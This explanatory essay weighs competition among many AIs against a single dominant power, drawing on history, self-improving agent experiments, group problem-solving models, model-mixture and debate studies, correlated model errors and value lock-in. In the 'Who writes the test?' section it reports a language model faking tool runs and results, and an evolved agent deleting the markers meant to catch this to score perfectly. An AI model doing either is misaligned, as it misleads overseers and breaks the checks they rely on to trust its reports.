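A ruler without rivals may not know how well it could be doing, even if it wants to improve. Some historians have used a similar idea to explain why modern industry began in Europe, where many states competed, rather than in China, which usually had a single government. In *The Fractured Land Hypothesis*, Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2020) trace the argument to Montesquieu in 1748 and name Joel Mokyr and Walter Scheidel among its recent supporters.

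Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe benefited because no empire reunited it after Rome fell. Rulers who fell behind their neighbors in war or trade could see it and had good reason to copy what worked. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Mokyr emphasizes that a thinker who angered one ruler could move to another's territory, while letters and books carried ideas across borders. On his account, division helped because European scholars remained a single community. Many small states that learned nothing from one another would have done much worse.

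Christopher Columbus is the usual example of how rivalry can help progress. The king of Portugal refused to pay for his voyage, but Columbus could ask other rulers, and Spain's eventually agreed. China's admirals had no other court to turn to when their own ended its great ocean voyages in the 15th century.

A good idea has a better chance of being accepted when several rulers can consider it. If each ruler has an 80% chance of rejecting it, five rulers who decide independently will all reject it only 33% of the time (0.8^5). But bad ideas also get more chances, and while Europe could survive the loss of a few ships, a world with very dangerous technology might not survive one bad decision.

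In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tested one part of the historical argument, the claim that geography kept Europe divided. They used detailed maps of terrain and farmland to simulate the growth of states from 1000 BC to AD 1500. The simulation usually left Europe fragmented and China united. Either terrain or the large area of fertile land in northern China was enough on its own to produce this pattern. In a summary that the blog (Roughly) Daily reprinted, the researchers acknowledge that the geographical explanation has many critics, including the economic historian Philip Hoffman.

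The simulation supports the wider argument a little, because if geography divided Europe, then Europe's inventiveness probably wasn't the cause of its division. But this doesn't show that division made Europe inventive. Europe remained divided for about a thousand years after Rome fell before it clearly overtook China, and China had developed printing and gunpowder while united under the Tang dynasty. India was often divided too, and had no industrial revolution of its own. Europe and China also differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish which difference mattered.

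A singleton could run a far better experiment by picking 50 of its 100 regions at random, trying a new policy there, and comparing them with the other 50. It would learn more about the policy this way than Europe's kings learned from centuries of rivalry. But the experiment would only reveal differences between regions. If all 100 relied on the same AI to plan their economies, and that AI wasted a third of what they could have produced, comparing regions wouldn't reveal the loss because they would all share it.

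### Removing what fails

Rivalry also moves resources to whoever uses them best. Suppose half of an industry's workers are at a company that makes 10 units per worker per hour, and half are at one that makes 20. The average is 15. If the more productive company grows until it employs 80% of the workers, the average rises to 18, although nobody has invented anything.

A singleton could order the same change without waiting for a bankruptcy. But it would have to close its own projects, including ones run by its most trusted advisers, and powerful organizations often protect themselves instead. Griffith and Van Reenen describe how a dominant technology company can buy a promising start-up, or make its own products work badly with a competitor's. The second tactic was central to the European Commission's 2004 case against Microsoft. So competition reliably removes failures only as long as the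 strongest competitor can't get rid of its challengers.

Rivalry can also remove things worth keeping. Conquest eliminated states that were weak in war, some of which may have been better at science than their conquerors. A singleton could judge each project on its merits, but if its central planning declined in the way Hanson describes, there would be no rival to replace it.

### Variety

Even projects that deserve to fail may contain ideas that become useful later. Experiments in AI training test this most directly, because researchers can rerun the same search with and without its failures.

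DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. Its opponent improved whenever it did, so the two were always evenly matched.

This worked less well in the video game StarCraft II, where a strategy can beat the latest opponent and lose to an older one. Rock-paper-scissors has the same problem. An agent that starts with rock and trains only against its latest version will learn paper, then scissors, then rock again. To avoid this, DeepMind trained AlphaStar (2019) in a league of varied agents. The main agents played one another and many earlier versions, while agents called exploiters trained to find the main agents' weaknesses. AlphaStar eventually ranked above 99.8% of human players. But it had started by imitating recorded human games, so some of its variety came from outside the league.

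Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested whether it helps to keep earlier versions when an AI rewrites its own program. They started with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. The model itself never changed, but the agent could edit the program around it. Each of the 80 rounds had three steps:

1. The system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
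2. The parent studied its results on a programming test, chose a new feature, and added it to a copy of its own code.
3. The system tested the new agent and archived it if it could still edit code, even if its score was poor.

The researchers compared this with versions that always modified the best agent so far, or always modified the latest one that still worked. The table gives the share of problems each version solved on two sets of programming tasks.

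| | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Any archived agent can be a parent | 50% | 38% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| The latest agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |

Two ancestors of the most successful SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents. A system that always built on the best agent would have skipped both. The full system's advantage probably wasn't just luck, at least on Polyglot, where its three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

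A company whose new product is worse than its old one may go bankrupt before anyone can improve the new one. A singleton could keep thousands of disappointing designs for centuries, so it might explore more patiently than competing companies.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, presents this kind of evolutionary search as one of the field's representative approaches. It puts the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates agents by how well their descendants perform, in the same family.

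A follow-up, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also let agents rewrite the procedure they used to improve themselves. On one task, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the median score was 0.71 with an archive and 0 without one. On the second, designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot, the scores were 0.372 with an archive and 0.116 without. The first comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the starting agent also scored 0 simply for answering in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. There were only five runs of each version, and results without an archive varied widely.

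The procedures that agents had developed on these tasks also helped with a new task, grading solutions to very hard math problems. In 50 rounds, they produced agents that scored 0.63, while the original procedure typically produced agents that scored 0. But when both groups could keep improving their procedures for 200 rounds, they reached 0.64 and 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. The earlier experience helped agents improve sooner, but it didn't clearly raise their final scores.

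In all these experiments, one developer supplied every competitor and set the rules, so the results are good evidence that a search can benefit from variety without independent rivals. But the variety was limited, because the self-modifying agents were different programs built around the same few language models. All the agents in an archive could still share those models' gaps in knowledge or skill.

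### Who writes the test?

Internal rivals compete to pass a test that the ruler has written. If the test has a mistake, adding rivals won't correct it and may make its effects worse.

This happened on a small scale with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The language model sometimes reported running a program it hadn't run, and made up the results. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to evolve agents that didn't do this. To detect made-up results, they had the agent's code insert markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was only imitating tool use. After just two modifications, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to. The model could still make up results, but the test could no longer detect them. Another agent made real progress on the problem but got a lower score.

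The researchers had even hidden the checking code, because they had found that agents cheated more often when they could see it. The cheating agent would have won on score alone, but the researchers also cared about the made-up results, so they discovered the trick.

More competition makes this kind of failure more likely. Suppose each new agent has a 1% chance of finding a way to cheat. The chance that at least one of 80 agents finds one is 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55%, and with 1,000 agents it is almost certain. An agent that cheats gets a high score, which makes it a likely parent for the next generation.

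As a precaution, a singleton could keep some tests secret, change them often, and reward some of its AIs for finding flaws in them, much as AlphaStar's exploiters looked for flaws in other players. These AIs would catch many mistakes, but the ruler would still decide, by its own standards, whether something they reported was a flaw. In both self-improvement studies, the main experiments kept the rules for scoring agents and choosing parents out of the agents' reach. *Hyperagents* gives safety as one reason for this. Nobody outside a singleton could keep the singleton's standards out of its reach in the same way.

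Independent rivals face tests that no single ruler set, such as whether customers buy their products and whether they survive a war. These tests can be terrible measures of what is worth having, as Alexander's argument about competition shows. But when rivals judge success in different ways, one may notice what another's test leaves out.

In much of science and engineering, nature provides this check. If a singleton's test approved a bad bridge design, the bridge would still fall down. A singleton could therefore probably go on correcting its physics for a very long time without rivals. But nature provides no such check on a singleton's idea of a good life. If the singleton judged its policies by how rarely people complained, its internal rivals might compete to produce people who never complained, and each generation would count as better off than the last by the singleton's own measure.

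## Do different AIs together find more than one strong AI?

A singleton can learn from the physical world that its bridge design is bad, but it has to think of a better one itself. Several AIs that think differently might come up with more alternatives than a single AI could, even one stronger than any of them.

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) expect deep breakthroughs to come from varied teams of AIs. They accept that AI might surpass people at every kind of intellectual work, but they criticize companies for building, testing and marketing AI as though the goal were one supreme model.

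They expect varied teams to have three advantages. The first is a wider search, because an obstacle that stops one member may not stop another. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images revealed constraints on the structure of DNA that James Watson and Francis Crick used to work out the double helix. Varied teams also take longer to agree, which gives members time to find evidence for unpopular ideas. Doctors blamed ulcers on stomach acid for decades, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept pursuing the bacterial theory, and in 1984 two of them published strong evidence for it. Finally, a team can include both careful and daring members, while a single researcher finds it hard to be both. The Wright brothers could take a risk on an unlikely approach to flight while others worked more cautiously.

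Singer and Garzino Demo picked cases that turned out well, so they can't show how often variety helps. The DNA example is also ambiguous, because Franklin contributed data as well as a different way of thinking. A single AI could have had both the images and the skill to interpret them.

A developer can make AIs differ by adding randomness to one model's answers, by telling copies of a model to reason like an economist or a political theorist, or by building models with different training data and architectures. Singer and Garzino Demo think different data and architectures produce the deepest differences, because critics simulated by one model share its gaps in knowledge. But a singleton could use all of these methods too.

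### Agents on a ring

The mathematical support for a wider search comes mostly from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains that they meant cognitive diversity, not differences in race or gender.

Their simulation has 2,000 points arranged in a ring, each with a random value. An agent looks for the highest value by following a rule made of three different numbers from 1 to 20. Suppose its rule is 3, 7, 12. It looks three points ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same with seven points, then twelve, then three again. It stops after three checks in a row without finding a higher value. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible rules. In a group, each agent starts where the previous one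 stopped, and the group finishes when no member can find a higher value.

Hong and Page compared the ten agents that did best alone with ten agents chosen at random. The random group found higher values. Hong and Page's explanation was that the best agents resembled one another and so got stuck in the same places.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson repeated the simulation and got the same result. Her lists of agents show why. The ten best agents in one run used only ten different step lengths between them, and several had the same three numbers in a different order. A sample group of ten random agents used 19 different step lengths.

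A group gets stuck at any point that is higher than all the points its members can look at from there. When values are random, a point has a 1 in 11 chance of being higher than the ten others that the group of best agents can look at, and a 1 in 20 chance of being higher than the 19 others that the random group can look at. With 2,000 points, the group of best agents would therefore have about 2,000 ÷ 11 = 182 places to get stuck, and the random group about 2,000 ÷ 20 = 100.

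By the same arithmetic, one agent that could use all 20 step lengths would get stuck at only about 95 points. So a variety of methods helps on the ring, even if one agent has them all. Thompson points out that a really able agent would check all 2,000 points and always find the highest. Hong and Page's agents can't do this because each is limited to three step lengths. How well the ring represents AI therefore depends on whether one AI can master many ways of working. Singer and Garzino Demo doubt that it can.

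### What the theorem assumes

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which Page later compared in certainty to 1 + 1 = 2. It assumes that:

- no agent finds the best solution from every starting point
- from every point except the best one, at least one agent can move on
- one agent is better on average than all the others
- several copies of an agent do no better than one copy

Thompson objects that these assumptions are nearly the same as the conclusion. If some agent can always make progress, a group that contains every kind of agent will always reach the best solution, while a group of identical copies sometimes won't.

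Thompson illustrates this with six agents, one for each face of a die. In 50 throws, all six agents will almost certainly come up. In 10,000 throws, the best 50 agents that come up will almost certainly be copies of the same agent. The theorem compares groups like these, so it doesn't show that a varied team beats a team of different experts. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes a similar criticism. Thompson also found that the theorem is false as stated unless every point has a different value.

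She also tested the simulation's explanation by choosing groups whose members differed as much as possible on Hong and Page's own measure. These groups did worse than a typical random group. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which describes another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* suggests that diversity tends to matter more than ability when a group is estimating a quantity, and less on hard technical or mathematical problems.

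One of Thompson's objections is weaker for AI than for people. She thought the theorem was useless for hiring because an employer can't clone job applicants. But AI companies run thousands of copies of their best models, so a team of identical experts is a realistic alternative to a varied one. However, a language model often gives different answers to the same question, so extra copies may well help.

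### When talking less helps

The case for delaying agreement draws partly on simulations by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. In these simulations, scientists choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that might be better or worse. Each scientist uses the treatment they believe is better, then revises that belief based on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. Once everyone has given up on the new treatment, nobody learns anything more about it.

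Suppose a new treatment cures 60% of patients and the old one cures 50%. A doctor who tries the new treatment on ten patients has a 17% chance of curing four or fewer. If a few such results come early and everyone hears about them, the whole profession may return to the old treatment permanently. If news travels slowly, some doctors will still be using the new treatment when better results arrive. Zollman found that communities with fewer links could be more likely to settle on the better treatment, although they took longer.

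*In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) changed the model's settings and found that this benefit often disappeared. It appeared mainly when learning was difficult, with few researchers, small samples or little difference between the options. In the example above, a doctor who treated 100 patients would have only about a 2% chance of curing fewer than half, so there would be much less early bad luck to guard against. The paper concludes that reducing communication is "a robustly poor recommendation".

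Thousands of AIs running experiments would often have plenty of data, so they might gain little from talking less to each other. But some of the most important scientific questions start with very little data, which is closer to the conditions in which Zollman's effect appears. For example, researchers may have to decide whether one strange result justifies ten years of work.

Who talks to whom may also matter. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) found in simulations that groups did best when agents with different abilities were neighbors. In the long run, groups also did better when agents with similar knowledge were neighbors, because the population as a whole stayed varied for longer. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review, reports that groups of language-model agents explore better with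 a few well-placed distant links than with links everywhere. A single owner could rearrange such links at any time, whereas independent companies share only what they choose to share or fail to keep secret.

### Mixing models, or asking the best one again

Experiments with language models can compare a varied team with repeated attempts by one strong model. Early results favored variety. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several open models answer each request, then passed their answers to other models, which used them to write better ones. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge based on GPT-4 compares a system's answers with GPT-4's own, the mixture won 65.1% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model than any in the mixture, won 57.5%.

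But the mixture used both several models and several answers. To separate the two effects, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, compared taking one answer from each of six models with taking six answers from the best of them. The same model combined the answers in both cases. In their tests, six answers from the best model won 65.7% of comparisons, the mixture of six models won 59.1%, and the best model by itself won 53.1%.

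A different model combined the answers, so this wasn't quite one model working alone. When Li and colleagues used a top-ranked model both to produce the answers and to combine them, its score rose only from 76.7% to 78.5%. The combining model may therefore have contributed some of the larger gain, although the top-ranked model also had less room to improve.

The researchers then used three small models with different strengths, which should favor a mixture. One was best at general knowledge, one at predicting what short computer programs do, and one at math. They tried 13 mixtures of six answers, and the general-knowledge model combined the six answers each time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

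| | Knowledge | Code | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from the best model for the task | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| The best of the 13 mixtures on each task | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Six answers from the best model for the task | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |

On code and math, even the best mixture did worse than the specialist answering once. On math, combining six of the specialist's answers also did slightly worse than asking it once, presumably because the model that combined them was bad at math. When the specialist combined its own answers instead, it scored 69.8.

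Repeated sampling has one advantage in this comparison, because it uses the best model for each task and someone has to know which model that is. Li and colleagues therefore also used the single model with the best average across the three tasks. It scored 59.7. Two of the 13 mixtures beat it, but by less than half a point.

Li and colleagues tested more than 70 mixtures and found that both quality and variety helped, but quality helped more. A typical increase in quality had about 1.4 times the effect of a typical increase in variety on knowledge, 1.7 times on math and 3.2 times on code. This explains why adding a weaker model can lower accuracy. Adding answers from a second, equally good model to 30 answers from the first raised accuracy by about two points, while adding answers from a model that was five points worse lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

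### Do AIs learn from arguing?

Debate might let models correct one another, which combining their finished answers doesn't. In a typical debate, each model answers a question, reads the others' answers and revises its own, often for several rounds. This uses more computing power than asking once, so it is fairer to compare debate with a vote among independent answers produced with the same amount of computing power. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) describes several studies in which debate among copies of one model often failed to beat such a vote.

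Using different models hasn't reliably solved the problem. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) tested teams of three small models and found that mixed teams only occasionally beat the best team of identical models. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams that combined Qwen and Llama models got 33.7% on difficult arithmetic problems, while Qwen-only teams got 58.8%. Some of this gap may be because Llama was worse at arithmetic, but in a useful debate the better model would have persuaded the other. Agents in mixed teams gave in to one another about as often as agents in uniform teams did.

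Debate can also reduce the variety it depends on. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compared debate with voting on creative tasks, using models from different families. Debate raised the quality score from 79.2 to 85.6 in one setting and from 78.8 to 84.1 in another, but the ideas became less varied in both. This resembles the early agreement that worried Zollman. However, when a version of debate gave each agent its own way of looking at the task, variety rose above the level for voting while quality stayed about the same.

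These experiments mixed language models, so they didn't test the deepest differences that Singer and Garzino Demo recommend, such as the difference between a language model and a system built on formal logic. Most also used questions with known answers, while Singer and Garzino Demo are mainly interested in research that might take years. Zhang and colleagues studied self-modifying agents, which did better when they kept a varied archive of earlier versions. That process is probably closer to long-term research.

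### Finding the right answer in the pile

Agents on Hong and Page's ring can see whether a new point is higher than the old one, but AIs answering a legal question have no similar way to tell whether a new answer is better. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that Hong and Page's theorem requires an effective way to combine the agents' contributions but doesn't specify what makes one effective.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. The best single model got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3%. The vote often missed right answers that some models had given, partly because models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

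Stronger models have the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) studied 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On open-ended math, all the models failed on the same 5.2% of questions, so a system that chose among their answers, by voting or any other method, could not have scored above 94.8%. A statistical model of how their errors were related had predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%. Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best one unless the system had a good way to tell which model to trust on each question.

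Questions that every model gets wrong also contradict the theorem's assumption that some agent can always make progress. But Chen's limit applies only to systems that choose among finished answers. Agents that build on one another's partial work, as Watson and Crick did with Franklin's, could in principle solve a problem that none could solve alone.

The gap between 84.3% and 98.4% also shows how much a reliable check would help. If engineers can test every proposed design, a varied group needs only one of its 15 members to get it right. Without a way to tell good proposals from bad ones, the 14 members that are wrong can outvote the one that is right. Variety should therefore help most in fields such as engineering, and perhaps in mathematics when software can check proofs, and least on questions of judgment.

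### How a vote depends on shared errors

Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096, and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The majority is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time. If the models are identical, they are always wrong together, so the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single model.

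If the models behave identically on half of the questions and independently on the other half, the majority of three is wrong 15.2% of the time, halfway between the two results. With 15 models the figure falls to 10.2%. It can't fall below 10%, however many models vote, because voting doesn't help on the questions where they behave identically. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a more general version of this result for models whose errors are correlated.

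A common formula converts a group of similar models into an equivalent number of independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives it as

effective votes = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *N* is the number of votes and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.6 independent votes. The researchers tried to lower the correlation on competition math by telling a model to use a different strategy for each attempt, such as working backwards or trying small cases first. It didn't help. This is one test of the idea that copies of a model can provide variety by taking different perspectives, though it covers only one kind of problem.

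### How different are current models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. One dataset contained the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

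Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. If this continues, models may become more alike as they improve.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. A tempting wrong option attracts people as well as models, so independent thinkers would also agree more often than chance. The questions came from the MMLU dataset, where some wrong answers were marked as correct. If two good models both gave the right answer to such a question, they would count as sharing an error. This could explain part of the pattern among accurate models, but hardly all of it, because Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in 20 models' ratings of job applicants, many of whom humans also rated.

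Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on hiring. Each of 20 companies interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the companies ranked people at random, only 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each company used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Every company used the same job description, so some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for all of them. But an applicant whom one model wrongly ranked low would have had less chance of an interview elsewhere than the number of companies suggests.

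Later studies of AI "judges", models that rate other models' answers, mostly agree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges was worth only about 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that, on one test, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of weaker open-weight models was only 0.07. Including weaker judges could therefore make a panel more independent, but it didn't always make the panel's majority vote more accurate. Li and colleagues' mixtures had the same problem, since the most different models were often not the best.

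Models from different developers don't necessarily make different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of one of Google's Gemma models and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Errors were more independent when a model that tended not to commit to an answer was paired with a more decisive one. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that on a set of hard knowledge questions, 30 debating agents built on the same model were equivalent to 1.1 independent agents. Using three model families raised this only to 1.3.

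### Is there an "artificial hivemind"?

Shared errors on exams don't show whether models have similar ideas when there is no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, and had each model answer 100 of them, 50 times each. The researchers then used software to convert every answer into numbers representing its meaning, and calculated how similar pairs of answers were. Unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical ones would score 1.

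Jiang and colleagues found that different models' answers to the same request were nearly as similar as repeated answers from one model. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while the average for one model's answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river. DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. The researchers don't know the cause, but they suggest that developers may train on similar data or on text that other models wrote.

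*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. Even when two answers to the same request expressed clearly different ideas, their similarity was typically about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with roughly 61% of pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data. So the models were still repetitive, but much less so than a comparison with unrelated text implies.

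The models' answers may also be similar partly because people's answers are. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, and Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how often people would do so given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small pilot, but they suspected that AI had written most of the answers they received from online workers. Kim and colleagues mention a study by Wenger and Kenett that did compare models with people on creative tasks, and found that the models' answers were much more similar to one another than the people's were.

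Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to make the answers more varied by asking a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. This raised several measures of variety and made the most common idea less dominant, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly increase. Better instructions can probably recover some of the variety a model already has, but there's less evidence that they can add more.

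### Counting AIs and measuring variety

The experiments don't support a general rule that different AIs together find more than one strong AI does. A strong model that answers several times is hard for current mixtures to beat. Mixtures have their best chance when the models are about equally good and fail on different questions, and when there is a way to pick out the right answer.

A large group of AIs isn't necessarily a diverse one. If leading models' errors have a correlation of 0.42, a panel of three is equivalent to 1.6 independent votes, and a panel of a million to only 2.4. Five models with independent errors would provide five independent votes. The number of companies isn't a reliable measure of diversity either, because rivals copy so much from one another.

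A single developer might therefore have more cognitive diversity than fifty companies imitating the leader, but it would have to be willing to fund that variety even when its best model beat the others on every test.

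## Does having many AIs keep values open to change?

Many AIs could solve problems in different ways and still have the same goals. Pluralists hope that a world with many AIs would also preserve many values, so that people could keep revising them.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can still shape but may cool and set. The Crooked Timber blog post *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies the claims behind the comparison: society is fairly easy to shape now, people can influence its future values, and history tends to show "early plasticity, later rigidity". MacAskill fears that the values dominant when advanced AI arrives could last as long as civilization does, even if they are bad.

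A video by the channel A Happier World illustrates the idea with ancient China. During the Warring States period, Confucians competed with legalists, who favored harsh punishments and a powerful state, and with Mohists, who thought people should care about others as much as themselves. The state of Qin, influenced by legalism, conquered its rivals in 221 BC, and its ruler suppressed the competing schools to fix one set of values in place. His dynasty fell 15 years later. Confucianism then became the leading philosophy. According to the video, it kept official support through many changes of ruler, until 1912.

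### Four combinations

| | Values fixed | Values open |
|---|---|---|
| **One power** | An AI enforces a permanent constitution | An AI keeps the peace while people go on debating |
| **Many powers** | A treaty fixes each power's territory and values | Rivals argue with, copy and sometimes conquer one another |

A ruling AI could enforce the same constitution for millions of years if the methods that Finnveden and colleagues describe worked. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* adds that such a regime might need very little force. Most new citizens would probably be AIs, and the regime could design them to approve of it, so it wouldn't have to watch them.

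A single power could also protect disagreement. MacAskill imagines a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which people are safe from catastrophe and work out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. A single power built for this might stop wars, guarantee every faction a hearing, and carry out what people decide in regular votes.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that a power strong enough to protect the debate could also end it. He also doubts that deliberation has changed values much so far. A dictator might choose to reflect or to give up power, but Forethought thinks this is less likely than in an open society, because a dictator never has to listen to opponents or answer their arguments. People who seize absolute power may also be unusually cruel or self-absorbed.

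Many powers could lock in their values too, through the kind of AI-enforced treaty that Forethought describes. If a treaty gave each of ten powers a tenth of the stars forever and banned changes to any territory's founding laws, ten sets of values would survive, but none could improve. Strong defenses around each star system could preserve the same division without a treaty. The division could also happen early, since by Forethought's estimate a few minutes or hours of the sun's energy would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

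Individuals might also make their own values permanent. Forethought imagines that people who can edit their own minds might make their faith or party loyalty unshakeable, partly because their community expects it.

The last combination is closest to the present world. States copy one another's successes, and one state can try an idea before the rest commit to it. China did this on a smaller scale in 1979, when it created a special economic zone around Shenzhen with more liberal rules than the rest of the country, and the results encouraged wider reforms. But this openness can end, as it did when Qin conquered its rivals. Hanson thinks competition might also eventually settle on whichever values compete best, though he expects values to converge much faster if a central authority limits competition.

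Having several powers prevents one form of lock-in, in which a single ruler imposes its values on everyone. Values could still be locked in through treaties, strong defenses or the design of minds.

### People who learn from AIs that learn from people

Values could also become fixed without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which AI models learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn from the people they have influenced. The paper supports the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

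The mathematical model works like 100 people and an AI trying to estimate how many fish a lake can support. Each person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement every week. The AI combines everybody's current estimates and announces the result, which each person combines with their own measurements. People treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told the AI earlier. They therefore count the same measurements twice, become too confident, and pass that confidence back to the AI.

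What happens next depends on

*n* × *a* × *b*,

where *n* is the number of people, *a* is how much the AI trusts each person, and *b* is how much each person trusts the AI. A trust of 0.1 means that the listener gives a stated opinion a tenth of the weight it claims to deserve. The product is the factor by which confidence grows on each trip around the loop.

If the product is 0.9, each measurement counts again at 0.9 of its weight, then at 0.81, and so on, adding up to about ten times its original weight. People become overconfident, but old and new measurements get roughly the same boost, so the estimates still approach the truth. If the product is 1.1, the weight of an early measurement grows about 14,000-fold in 100 trips. New measurements then have too little weight to correct the early ones, and everybody becomes certain of a wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that, in the model,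 this happens whenever the product is above 1. With 100 people, the product passes 1 when trust in each direction is only slightly more than 10%.

The condition may be harder to meet than it looks, because people probably give each individual opinion less weight when an AI summarizes millions of them. Fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion would also weaken the loop. Unlike the question about the lake, many questions about values may have no correct answer. On those questions, the loop would presumably entrench whatever opinion happened to be common early on.

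Qiu and colleagues' example has only one AI, but their general theorem can apply to several. Suppose trust is 0.12 in both directions, so the product for 100 people and one AI is 1.44. If half the people switch to a different AI and each AI learns only from its own 50 users, the product falls to 0.72 in each group, and both groups approach the truth. If both AIs learn from all 100 people, the product stays at 1.44, and the second AI makes no difference. Current models are probably closer to the second case, because developers train them on much the same data and sometimes on one another's output.

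Giving each group its own AI can also fail. If the 50 people in each group and an AI tailored to them trusted each other a little more, at 0.15 each way, the product would be 50 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 1.125, and each group would become certain of its own mistake.

In the simulation, 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played ordinary people with opinions on four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. Another copy played an expert. In each round, the simulated people consulted the expert and updated their opinions, without being told that the expert's view combined all of theirs. On every topic, opinions converged near one extreme of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average opinion moved from near 0.5 to around 0.9 over 200 rounds.

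This shows that the loop can work through ordinary language as well as numbers. But the researchers told the agents how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence that might have changed their minds. The same model played every part, so its tendencies may also have contributed to the agreement.

### A year of real conversations

To study actual people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with OpenAI's models over a year. They extracted 5.4 million concepts from the chats and arranged them in a tree that runs from broad subjects to specific ones. To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts and found the smallest branch that contained both. If the branches are usually small, people are writing about similar things. The main tests covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

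The first test was whether diversity fell during the year. It fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5.

The second test was whether the trend turned downward when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend on that date suggests the new version contributed to it. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches the researchers could study. The evidence was weaker for the last GPT-3.5 version, where four of the six measures showed no significant change.

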